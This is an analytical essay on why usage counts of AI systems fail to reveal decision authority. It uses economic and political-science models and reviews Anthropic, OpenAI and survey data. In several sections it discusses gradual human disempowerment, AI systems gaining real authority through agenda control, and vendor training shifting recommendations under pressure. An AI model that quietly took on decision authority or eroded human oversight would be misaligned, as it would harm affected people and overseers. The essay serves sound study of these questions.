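# Why counts of AI use do not show who makes decisions

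## Decision authority, usage counts and the claim of human disempowerment

AI companies and national statistical offices publish figures on how many people use artificial intelligence, how often and for what. Many of these figures concern large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, draft documents and recommend actions. Usage figures alone cannot show whether humans are losing control over decisions, because that also depends on what people did with the output. Commentators nevertheless cite them as evidence both for and against that claim.

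Suppose two housing offices each consult the same AI system 500 times a week. In the first, a caseworker reads each application, decides whether to grant it, and then asks the system to write the letter. In the second, a caseworker uploads the applications, asks which ones to refuse, and signs the resulting list. The usage count is the same, but the first caseworker makes every decision, while in the second office the system's list may determine most decisions or only a few, depending on how closely the caseworker reads before signing.

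A *usage count* is any figure that tallies interactions with AI or the people who use it. Examples are the *task share*, the fraction of recorded AI interactions that fall under a given kind of task, and the *adoption rate*, the fraction of people or firms that say they use AI. The two offices have the same number of AI interactions, and both would count as adopters in a survey. A task share might separate them if its categories distinguish writing letters from assessing eligibility, but it would not show whether the second caseworker struck half the names off the list. Whether the caseworker did so bears on *decision authority*, the power to settle what a person or organisation does, regardless of who signs for it.

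### Formal and real authority

Economists have a standard account of how one person can have the right to make a decision while another effectively controls it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first *formal authority* and the second *real authority*. In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send up to them.

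Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at the start. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects would yield. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If she does not and he does, she approves his proposal. This is rational on her part. Some of the projects would do her real harm, so a blind choice of her own is a bad bet, and his favourite still leaves her better off than doing nothing as long as their interests are not too far apart. Her expected payoff is

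*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − (the cost of her effort),

where *B* is the profit from her preferred project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that profit she can expect from his.

Suppose a superior has formal authority over 100 decisions. She learns the payoffs in 20% of them, and her subordinate learns them in 90%. She controls the 20 decisions where she knows the payoffs. In another 72 (0.8 × 0.9 × 100), only he knows them, and his proposal goes through. In the remaining 8, neither knows enough to propose anything.

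The formula also shows why a superior might let this happen. She gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from learning the payoffs herself. If the subordinate knows the payoffs half the time and his favourite project gives her half of what she wants, that gain is 0.75*B*. If both figures rise to 90%, it falls to 0.19*B*. By the same reasoning, a more accurate AI system would give a manager good reason to check less, and she would lose real authority without anyone changing a rule. In the model, a superior also checks each subordinate less closely when she has more of them or less time. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they did nothing until it arrived.

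An uninformed superior still has some power in the model. If one of the plausible projects would cost her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint, where a superior could overrule a subordinate but lets minor matters go to encourage initiative. Their account of how to motivate a subordinate applies poorly to software, which needs no motivation. Athey, Bryan and Gans address this difference in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the principal can give a decision either to a human agent or to an AI whose choices are closer to what the principal wants. The principal may still prefer the human, because a person who expects to decide has a reason to study the options.

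*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, gives usable criteria for when human approval is more than a formality. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice.

### Control over the agenda

A person who understands every option may still have little say if someone else chose the options. *Agenda control* is power over which options or cases reach the person who decides. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled its effect on public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, a committee or bureau has the sole right to propose a budget to voters, and it wants the largest budget that a majority will pass. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a level that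 the law has already set.

If identical voters each want to spend 100 and dislike overshooting as much as undershooting, they will accept anything up to 120 when rejection leaves spending at 80, and anything up to 180 when it leaves spending at 20. The proposer can therefore get more spending approved when the fallback is worse, without anyone interfering with the vote. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this with Oregon school budgets, where the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916 and so varied widely for reasons outside any current school board's control.

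A recruiter who receives ten names out of 400 applications from an AI screening tool is in a similar position to the Oregon voter. The recruiter can choose freely among the ten, and the fallback is reading the other 390. But the result depends on the proposer having a monopoly. A recruiter who can open the rejected files, or run the search again with different criteria, is better placed than the voter, provided that recruiters actually do this. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, connects this point to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. On this account, a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

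Political scientists faced a related problem in studies of American cities. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) criticised colleagues who looked for power only in decisions they could observe. People also exercise power by confining decisions to "safe" issues, an idea the two had introduced in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). If a screening tool removes an application before anyone reads it, researchers have no disagreement to observe.

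Frequent acceptance of an AI system's output can reflect the user's authority. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills that members will accept may see every one enacted and yet have no power over Congress. Similarly, a user who gives a system detailed instructions, and discards drafts until one fits, will accept nearly everything at the end. Aghion and Tirole saw the same difficulty in measuring real authority inside firms. Anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates has to correct for the proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to be overruled.

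### From an interaction to a consequence

Five links connect a person's use of an AI system to any effect on other people, and the two housing offices differ at every one.

| Link | Office that words letters | Office that selects refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The caseworker enters a decision and asks for a letter | The caseworker uploads applications and asks whom to refuse |
| Output | A draft letter | A list of names |
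| What the person does with the output | Corrects the wording | Signs the list, or checks and changes it |
| Decision | The caseworker settled it beforehand | Refusals follow the signed list |
| Institutional consequence | Applicants get clearer letters | Applicants lose housing support, and the office may stop training people to assess claims |

A usage count measures interactions with AI. An adoption rate measures less, only whether a person or firm uses AI at all. A task share gives some information about the output, because the task category indicates what kind of thing the user asked for. None of these figures measures the remaining links.

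Organisations differ most in how machine outputs enter their decision procedures, and according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), the distribution of authority depends on this. One office might rule that a refusal recommended by a machine stands unless a caseworker objects within a day, and another might require written reasons for each refusal. The same list of recommended refusals has far more force under the one-day rule, even if the number of interactions is the same.

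An observed count of zero AI use is more informative about who makes decisions than a high count. If nobody in an office uses AI, and no outside supplier sends the office cases that AI has already sorted, then AI does not determine that office's decisions.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

The broadest claim people attach to these figures concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces their participation. In their view, these systems serve human interests fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For example, a government that depends on its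 citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second reason matters more than it seems to, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and tends to depend less on its citizens.

If AI takes over labour and judgement, both supports weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. The loss of human influence in one system then spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying, and a state that hands out AI-generated income gains leverage over the people who live on it. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one does exactly what its operator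 asked. At the extreme, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and cannot reverse the change.

The claim of human disempowerment is a hypothesis about where current incentives lead. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that only a small number of economic choices had passed to automated systems, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics.

In their argument, people can lose real authority over a country while keeping formal authority throughout. They describe states where "nominally humans hold sovereignty and even vote for their preferences" while the high-level decisions have moved away from citizens and even from politicians. Elected politicians still pass the laws, but they rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Meanwhile, the economy may grow quickly by the usual measures.

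The hypothesis is therefore mainly about whether decisions, and what institutions do as a result, still respond to what people want. Heavy use of AI is equally compatible with the hypothesis and with people using AI to get more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from loss of influence as an open research question. Most of the indicators they propose, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, measure something other than how much AI is used.

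Part of the argument does not depend on who makes individual decisions. If a state no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes, their bargaining position weakens even if human officials still decide every case carefully. Evidence that AI is replacing paid work is directly relevant to that premise. Usage counts are weak evidence here too, because an interaction may replace an hour of someone's labour, make that hour more productive, or do neither.

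### Who gains the authority

A reader could accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about labour and still expect a few people to gain the lost power. "Humans are losing control" can refer to at least three different shifts, each with a different beneficiary.

Decision authority shifts from humans to AI when outcomes follow from a system's output and no person effectively chose them. In the housing office, this happens if the caseworker signs without reading, no manager set the criteria, and nobody can explain why a given name is on the list. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with this shift, and they note that the existing debate often focuses on power becoming concentrated among a few people. They doubt that close supervision would prevent the shift to AI, since AI labour may become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee.

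**From some humans to others who use AI.** Suppose the office's director installs the system to impose a stricter refusal policy on caseworkers who used to exercise discretion. The caseworkers lose authority and the director gains it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people and institutions in this way without acting independently, and while behaving just as its operators intend. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a much larger version, in which AI systems displace human workers and most people lose much of their economic and political power. The small version may come sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, contends that humans will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents.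 Concentration of power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, one would also have to explain why the available means of correction fail.

**From humans to the firm that builds the system**

Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for an arrangement in which an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The organisation can rewrite its prompts and workflows, and its staff can rephrase their questions, but only the vendor can change the training.

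Park tested how much room that leaves, using 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend continuing or halting production. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three added pressures: shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal meant that a model favoured the cautious option at least half the time in neutral terms but mostly recommended the other option under pressure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before its developer trained it to follow instructions and respect certain values, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

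The Llama comparison is the strongest part of this evidence, because the two versions share an architecture and differ only in the later training. Park had no version of the commercial models without that training to compare. All the models were small and the pressures were deliberately simple, so a company that supplied a detailed brief might shift the output more. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, not what people did with it. If a plant manager reads a recommendation to halt production and keeps the plant running, the vendor has gained nothing.

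These shifts can happen together, and one party can lose control without another gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as belonging to a particular entity. A government can strengthen its control at the expense of the people, for example, but several entities can also lose control at once. As a reason to worry about simultaneous loss, the paper cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. This usage count supports the inference that a fault at one supplier could affect many companies at the same time. It does not show that the three suppliers determine their customers' decisions, which depends on what those customers do with the output.

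## What published counts of AI use record

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hold records of what their customers typed and what the model returned. Each company samples those records, has a model label each one, and publishes the share that received each label. Statistical offices have no such records, so they ask firms whether they use AI. The unit counted varies between figures, and it determines which changes in the world can affect the figure.

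### From a conversation to a percentage

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, follows this procedure. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the company's chat site. A Claude model matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, by working down a tree from broad groups of tasks to narrow ones. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, then added up the rest by occupation. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of the total.

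Because the results are shares, a task's share can fall even as people do more of it with AI. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations in one month are about coding. If coding conversations then double to 80 while all others triple to 180, coding's share drops to about 31%. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, but the number of coding conversations could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

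Handa and colleagues also reported that about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. A task counted once 15 conversations (0.0015% of a million) from five accounts had matched it, so the figure does not show how much of their work people in those occupations hand to AI. Physical therapists, for example, reached the quarter mark through tasks in research and patient education. All these shares describe one company's users, and a chat that matches a physical therapist's task may come from a patient.

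Anthropic changed the procedure in its June 2026 report because Claude now often works through long tasks with little conversation. The company now samples conversations continuously instead of from a single week. It also labels the main output of each conversation, so the Index now covers outputs as well as interactions. Its classifier found an output in 93% of conversations in the chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. But a strategy document counts the same whether a company adopts it or its author deletes it.

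### What "automation" means in the Index

The model that labels tasks also labels how the user and Claude worked together. The Index groups these patterns of interaction, five in all, under two headings. *Automation* covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further exchange, and feedback loops, in which the user reports results such as error messages to Claude until the task is done. *Augmentation* covers refining a draft together, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check one's work.

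| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Business customers' API traffic, August 2025 | 77% | 12% |

The Claude.ai rows follow the series that Anthropic (2026) published in January. Handa and colleagues originally reported the first split as 43% and 57%. The last row comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to Claude without anyone opening a chat window.

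When automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that "users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy". By November, augmentation was ahead again. Changing the labelling model can move the automation share by as much as it fell between August and November. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with an older version of Claude, the share was 45%, against 49% with the newer one. With the older version's labels, automation had still risen since January, but by less.

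The 77% figure for businesses is a share of API records, each of which is one prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A person who exchanges 20 messages with Claude.ai adds one conversation to the data, while a program that sends 20 requests can add 20 records. A few programs that send many requests can therefore outweigh many that send few. The figure also partly reflects how software uses the API. Programs rarely reply to ask for revisions, so their requests will usually look like complete delegation.

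Suppose a law firm's software sends Claude a contract and receives a summary. The software might show the summary to a lawyer, who checks it against the contract and rewrites half of it, or it might email the summary straight to the client. Both cases leave the same API record, and a classifier would label both as automation. Appel and colleagues write that in such deployments "the output flows directly to end users or downstream systems". This is probably true of many of them, but the transcripts end with Claude's response, so the 77% does not measure how often this happens. Even when the output does go directly to an end user, that user may be the person who makes the decision.

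The labels describe the form of an exchange, which is a poor guide to what is at stake. Handa and colleagues illustrate the directive pattern with a request to format technical documentation, which transfers almost no authority. If a manager drafts a list of people to lay off, asks Claude to check it and changes three names on its advice, the exchange would count as augmentation, even though Claude's advice changed who lost a job.

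Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart even by the form of the conversation. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks for an edited email and then asks for a more casual version. Its example of collaborative refinement, which counts as augmentation, is a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then asks for some concrete metrics. In both, the user reads a draft and requests a change.

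Handa and colleagues note that people may edit a response after they leave the chat, so the true share of collaborative work could be higher than their figure. The figure can also be too high, as when someone refines a draft over ten messages and then sends the final version unread. They write that "our usage data cannot reveal how Claude's outputs are actually used in practice." For instance, they could not observe whether users checked an answer against other sources or pasted it into a document unchanged.

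PYMNTS, a trade publication, nevertheless treated the split as evidence about control when it headlined its article on the November 2025 data *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Oversight requires someone to examine the output and be able to stop it. If a user asks Claude to explain a tax rule and files a return based on the answer without checking it, no one has overseen the output, but the Index would still count the conversation as learning, a form of augmentation.

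The June 2026 report shows how much the form of an exchange depends on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude works more independently, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic also scores Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, but neither that score nor the number of rounds shows whether anyone read the post before publishing it.

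For the same report, Anthropic linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which provided evidence beyond the transcripts. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on six aspects of their jobs over the coming year, including pay, job security and their own autonomy. This counts against assuming that people who delegate more feel they are losing control. However, the survey recorded expectations, and people already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. Anthropic concludes that "usage data only carries so much information".

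### Messages to ChatGPT

OpenAI calculates its published shares from the number of messages. A chat in which a user sends 30 messages adds 30 to OpenAI's total, while the Index would count it as one conversation. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports that people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. With about 700 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 25 messages per user per week.

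*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to categorise consumers' messages. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". A "doing" message requests an output such as a draft or a program. An "expressing" message shares a thought or feeling without requesting anything.

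The 49% includes messages that don't seek advice, though it is sometimes read as the share that do. OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice that helps the user to be better informed or to decide better. The category therefore includes both a question about the height of a mountain and a question about whether to leave a job. It may also leave out some requests for advice, because OpenAI counts planning as doing.

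Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. This is a reasonable account of what many people want from ChatGPT, but it does not show how much the support changed their decisions. A request for advice adds one message to the count whether the user follows the advice, ignores it, or had already decided and wanted reassurance.

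The names of the categories can mislead in the same way as "automation". In the housing office where the caseworker decides every case and then requests a letter, the request counts as "doing". If the caseworker in the other office asks which applicants to refuse, that could count as "asking". "Doing", which suggests more delegation, would then apply to the office where the human has more authority.

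OpenAI now updates the data regularly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that they are more than twice as likely to use it for "doing" at work as outside work. This compares two settings and does not show a change over time, although the title suggests one. A separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tracked use over time and found that task delegation had not grown, while "expressing" had risen to about a fifth of conversations in each country.

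OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". The series therefore does not cover decisions that organisations make through company accounts.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which reports every two weeks. Until November 2025, the main question asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed the ending to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to draft emails could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes after it.

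Under the old wording, the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. Under the new wording, it ranged between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and was 19.8% on 3 May. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Adoption was already growing before the wording changed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates a 68% rise over the year to September 2025. But the increase from about 10% to 17% reflects both growth in adoption and a broader question.

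A firm adds one to this count when it first answers yes. The count stays the same if the firm's use then grows from one employee drafting emails to a system that approves every loan. Weighting by employment does not solve this problem. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% by firm and 91% by employment, even if just three people in the large firm use the software.

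Counts of AI use vary with the unit counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. In 23% of firms, workers used it for their tasks. Some workers use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without any workers using it for tasks. Allen reports that in a survey of individuals in November 2025, about 41% said they used generative AI for work.

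The part of the working paper closest to decisions is its breakdown of AI use by function. Among adopting firms, 45% used AI in strategy and business development. That figure would include a firm where a model chose which market to enter, and also one where a model tidied the slides for a meeting where the directors chose. The paper also reports that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks. This figure comes from firms' descriptions of their own operations, while the Index's augmentation share comes from a classifier applied to transcripts, so the two are not comparable.

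Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten people whether they use any of several listed AI technologies. In 2025, 20% used at least one, up from 13.5% a year earlier. One item on the list covers software that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. An enterprise that ticks this item reports that it uses such software, but not whether staff can overrule it.

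| Figure | What adds one | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | A user starts a new conversation | The user acts on the answer without checking it |
| Claude API records | A program sends a request and receives a response | An employee blocks the response before it takes effect |
| ChatGPT messages | A user sends another message | The user does the opposite of what ChatGPT advised |
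| Census adoption rate | A firm answers yes for the first time | A firm that already uses AI lets it set prices |
| Eurostat adoption rate | An enterprise reports its first listed technology | The enterprise abolishes human review of the output |
| Individuals' use at work | A person reports using AI for work | An employer tells that person to follow the AI's recommendations |

### Wide use and small effects in Denmark

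Research on Danish workers shows that a high adoption rate can be a poor guide to what happens next. A survey by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that, by late 2023, half of workers in the Danish occupations most exposed to chatbots had used ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked two rounds of surveys, covering 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces, to official records of earnings and hours. The occupations included teaching, journalism, law and software development.

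Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between workers who took up chatbots and those who did not, and also tested for effects using differences in employers' policies. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and little of that gain led to higher pay.

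The surveys ended in 2024, before AI systems routinely carried out long tasks by themselves, so the result may not hold for later systems. However, more recent US data show a similar result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related employment decreases in only 2% of firms. This evidence weakens any argument that infers lost work directly from wide adoption, including the argument for one of the ways Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose bargaining power.

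Neither study measured decision authority, so the evidence gives no comparable reassurance about it. A caseworker who stops reading applications and signs whatever list the system produces may work the same hours for the same salary. An office could also halve its staff after automating its letters and filing, while the remaining staff still decide every case themselves.

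## Why one usage figure fits opposite answers about who decides

In statistics, data fail to *identify* a quantity when different values of it would have produced the same data. Collecting more of the same data does not help: if a shop records only its total takings, you can't tell from ten more years of totals whether it sells many cheap things or a few expensive ones. Counts of AI use likewise fail to identify who has decision authority. So does the rate at which people's final decisions match an AI system's output, though it seems a much closer measure of that authority.

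### What an agreement rate leaves open

That rate is the *agreement rate*, *A*, and it depends on two facts about the person who decides. In some share of cases, *q*, the person would have reached the AI's answer alone. In the remaining 1 − *q*, the person alone would have decided otherwise. The *deference rate*, *d*, is the share of those remaining cases in which the person follows the AI. As long as people keep their own answer when the AI agrees with it, all of the first group of cases end in agreement, along with a fraction *d* of the second:

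*A* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

An office that knows only *A* has one equation with two unknowns. Solving for the deference rate gives *d* = (*A* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If 95 of every 100 final decisions match the AI's output, all of these are possible:

| Share the person would have decided the same way alone (*q*) | Deference rate (*d*) | Decisions in 100 that the AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
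| 0.90 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 45 |

In the top row, a caseworker disagreed with the system five times and overruled it each time. In the bottom row, the caseworker would have decided differently in 50 cases but accepted the system's answer in 45 of them. Both rows have five overrides and the same agreement rate.

A low agreement rate is more informative than a high one because it tightly limits how many decisions the AI can change. Since *q* cannot be less than zero, *d* cannot be greater than *A*, so in an office with 10% agreement the AI can change at most ten decisions in 100.

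In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by the same comparison. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway, but a policeman who redirects the traffic does. Dahl measured the amount of power as the probability that the second person acts in a certain way if the first intervenes, minus the probability if the first does nothing. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over him is 0.98. Dahl had only relations among people in mind, but the same arithmetic works for an AI recommendation. The two probabilities are then *A* and *q*, and the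 difference between them is the last column of the table divided by 100.

Dahl also had trouble finding *q*. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using recorded votes because they had no systematic record of what each senator had done beforehand. That method would give the top rank to a senator who influenced no one but always guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, an AI system that copies a caseworker's past decisions might match the caseworker 95% of the time without changing any decision.

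Researchers who study AI advice have adopted measures that avoid the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two would have recommended different things, and leaves it undefined when both recommend the same thing. Reliance in this sense is the same as the deference rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both an "agreement fraction" over all decisions and a "switch fraction" over the cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI.

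Both measures require a record of what people decide without AI. Researchers can ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's output, or they can use a comparison group that doesn't see it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the second method, which divides the shift toward the AI's answer among people who saw its advice by the share of unaided people who disagree with the AI. If 50% of the unaided group match the AI and 95% of the advised group do, agreement rises by 45 of a possible 50 percentage points, a deference rate of 90%.

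*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, the participants were novices.

A high deference rate is not necessarily bad. If the AI was right in 45 of the 50 disagreements, the caseworker in the bottom row may have been right to defer 45 times. The rate measures who settled the disagreements, not whether they were settled well.

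The value of *q* also depends on what "alone" means, because a caseworker with an hour for each application may decide differently from one with four minutes. And AI can change *q*. Someone who has read a system's lists for three years may have learned its patterns and would now reach the same answers unaided. A test today would find little deference, even though the system had shaped the person's judgement.

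### Why a usage count does not give the agreement rate

Calculating *A* requires the final decision, but records of AI use often end before anyone makes it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote more about the same purchase in only 18, and no user reported buying, committed to buying or gave up the idea. Tannenbaum's employer, which helps brands track how AI systems present them, selected the conversations, and an AI assistant labelled them without independent human checks. The proportions therefore do not generalise, but missing decisions are still a problem for anyone who works from logs.

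Asking people afterwards is of limited help. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which about 57.5% of US adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Almost exactly as many said they had decided against a purchase because of one. Both figures count everyone who had ever done so, even once. If each conversation about a possible purchase has a 2% chance of leading the person to buy, 57% of people will have bought something after 42 conversations. If the chance is 20%, 59% will have done so after four. The survey result fits both rates, though one is ten times the other.

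Even a complete record of final decisions would leave four gaps between the number of uses and the AI's authority.

### Use without reliance

A purchasing manager asks an AI system for a second opinion on 200 orders. She has already placed 180 of them, and for the other 20 she reads the answer and keeps to her plan. The company's usage count goes up by 200, but the AI has changed no orders. If the answers happen to match her orders 190 times, the agreement rate is 95%.

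### Reliance by people who never use the system

A letting agent runs 300 people's rental applications through an AI screening system and rejects everyone it marks as high risk. A survey of the agent and the applicants would find an AI adoption rate of 0.3%, even though the housing of all 300 applicants depends on the system's result.

The same thing happens inside organisations. If an analyst asks a model to summarise 40 bids and a director awards the contract based on the summary, the director has relied on AI without using it, and may not know. Even people who use AI directly can be unaware of it. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) lists as one limitation that it did not capture "unconscious" use, where AI is built into a search engine or another product.

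### A few uses with large consequences

A housing office uses AI in 1,000 decisions a month. In 990 of them, staff choose an appointment time and ignore the AI's suggestion. In the other ten, they decide whether to evict a tenant and always follow the AI's recommendation, though they would have decided differently on their own. If all decisions count equally, the AI changes 1% of them. If an eviction decision counts ten times as much as an appointment, the AI changes 9% of the weighted total. If it counts 500 times as much, the AI changes 83%.

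There is no neutral way to set those weights. Dahl pointed out that nobody would equate persuading 49 undergraduates to support a policy with persuading 49 senators, and concluded that researchers must choose what to treat as comparable according to their purpose. Using an unweighted count is also a choice, because it treats an appointment and an eviction as equal. Court records about cancelled humanities grants in the United States illustrate how a short series of prompts can affect many people's livelihoods.

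Some usage data now include stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. Of the conversations with a task the model could assess, it rated 12% as high-stakes and 20% as having no lasting consequences. In legal and financial guidance, it rated about 24% as high-stakes. This improves on counting all conversations alike because it shows where a change in someone's decision would matter most. But the ratings describe the task a person brought, so a conversation about a contract still counts as high-stakes if the user then follows a solicitor's advice instead.

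### A human choice among options the AI selected

An AI may narrow 400 applicants to ten, and the recruiter may then reject its top-ranked candidate nine times in ten. That makes the agreement rate 10%, which looks like firm human control.

But the recruiter's favourite among all 400 may not be on the list. If the system's selections are unrelated to the recruiter's preferences, the favourite makes the list only 2.5% of the time (10 out of 400), so in 97.5% of searches the recruiter hires someone other than the person they would have chosen after reading every file. If the system has learned the recruiter's preferences perfectly, the favourite always makes the list and the screening changes only the hours spent. Both cases count as one use of AI, and in both the recruiter chooses freely from ten names.

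A low agreement rate therefore limits how much people can be deferring to the system in their final choice, but not how much the system controls the agenda. That control also needs to be compared with what would happen without the system. A recruiter without it might have read 50 files and stopped, and the order in which the applications arrived would then have decided much of the outcome.

### Votes and voting power

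A legislator's number of votes does not measure their power either. In the 1960s, some American legislatures considered giving members votes in proportion to the populations they represented. The lawyer John Banzhaf argued in 1965 that this would not distribute power in the same proportion. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) describes voting power as the ability to affect the decision. To measure it, one lists every possible combination of votes and counts those in which a given voter could change the result by voting differently.

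In an example from the Mathematics Democracy Institute, three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a measure needs 51 to pass. Any two parties can pass it, and no party can pass it alone. Each party can change the result only when the other two disagree, which happens in four of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, so the party with 2% of the votes is as powerful as either party with 49%.

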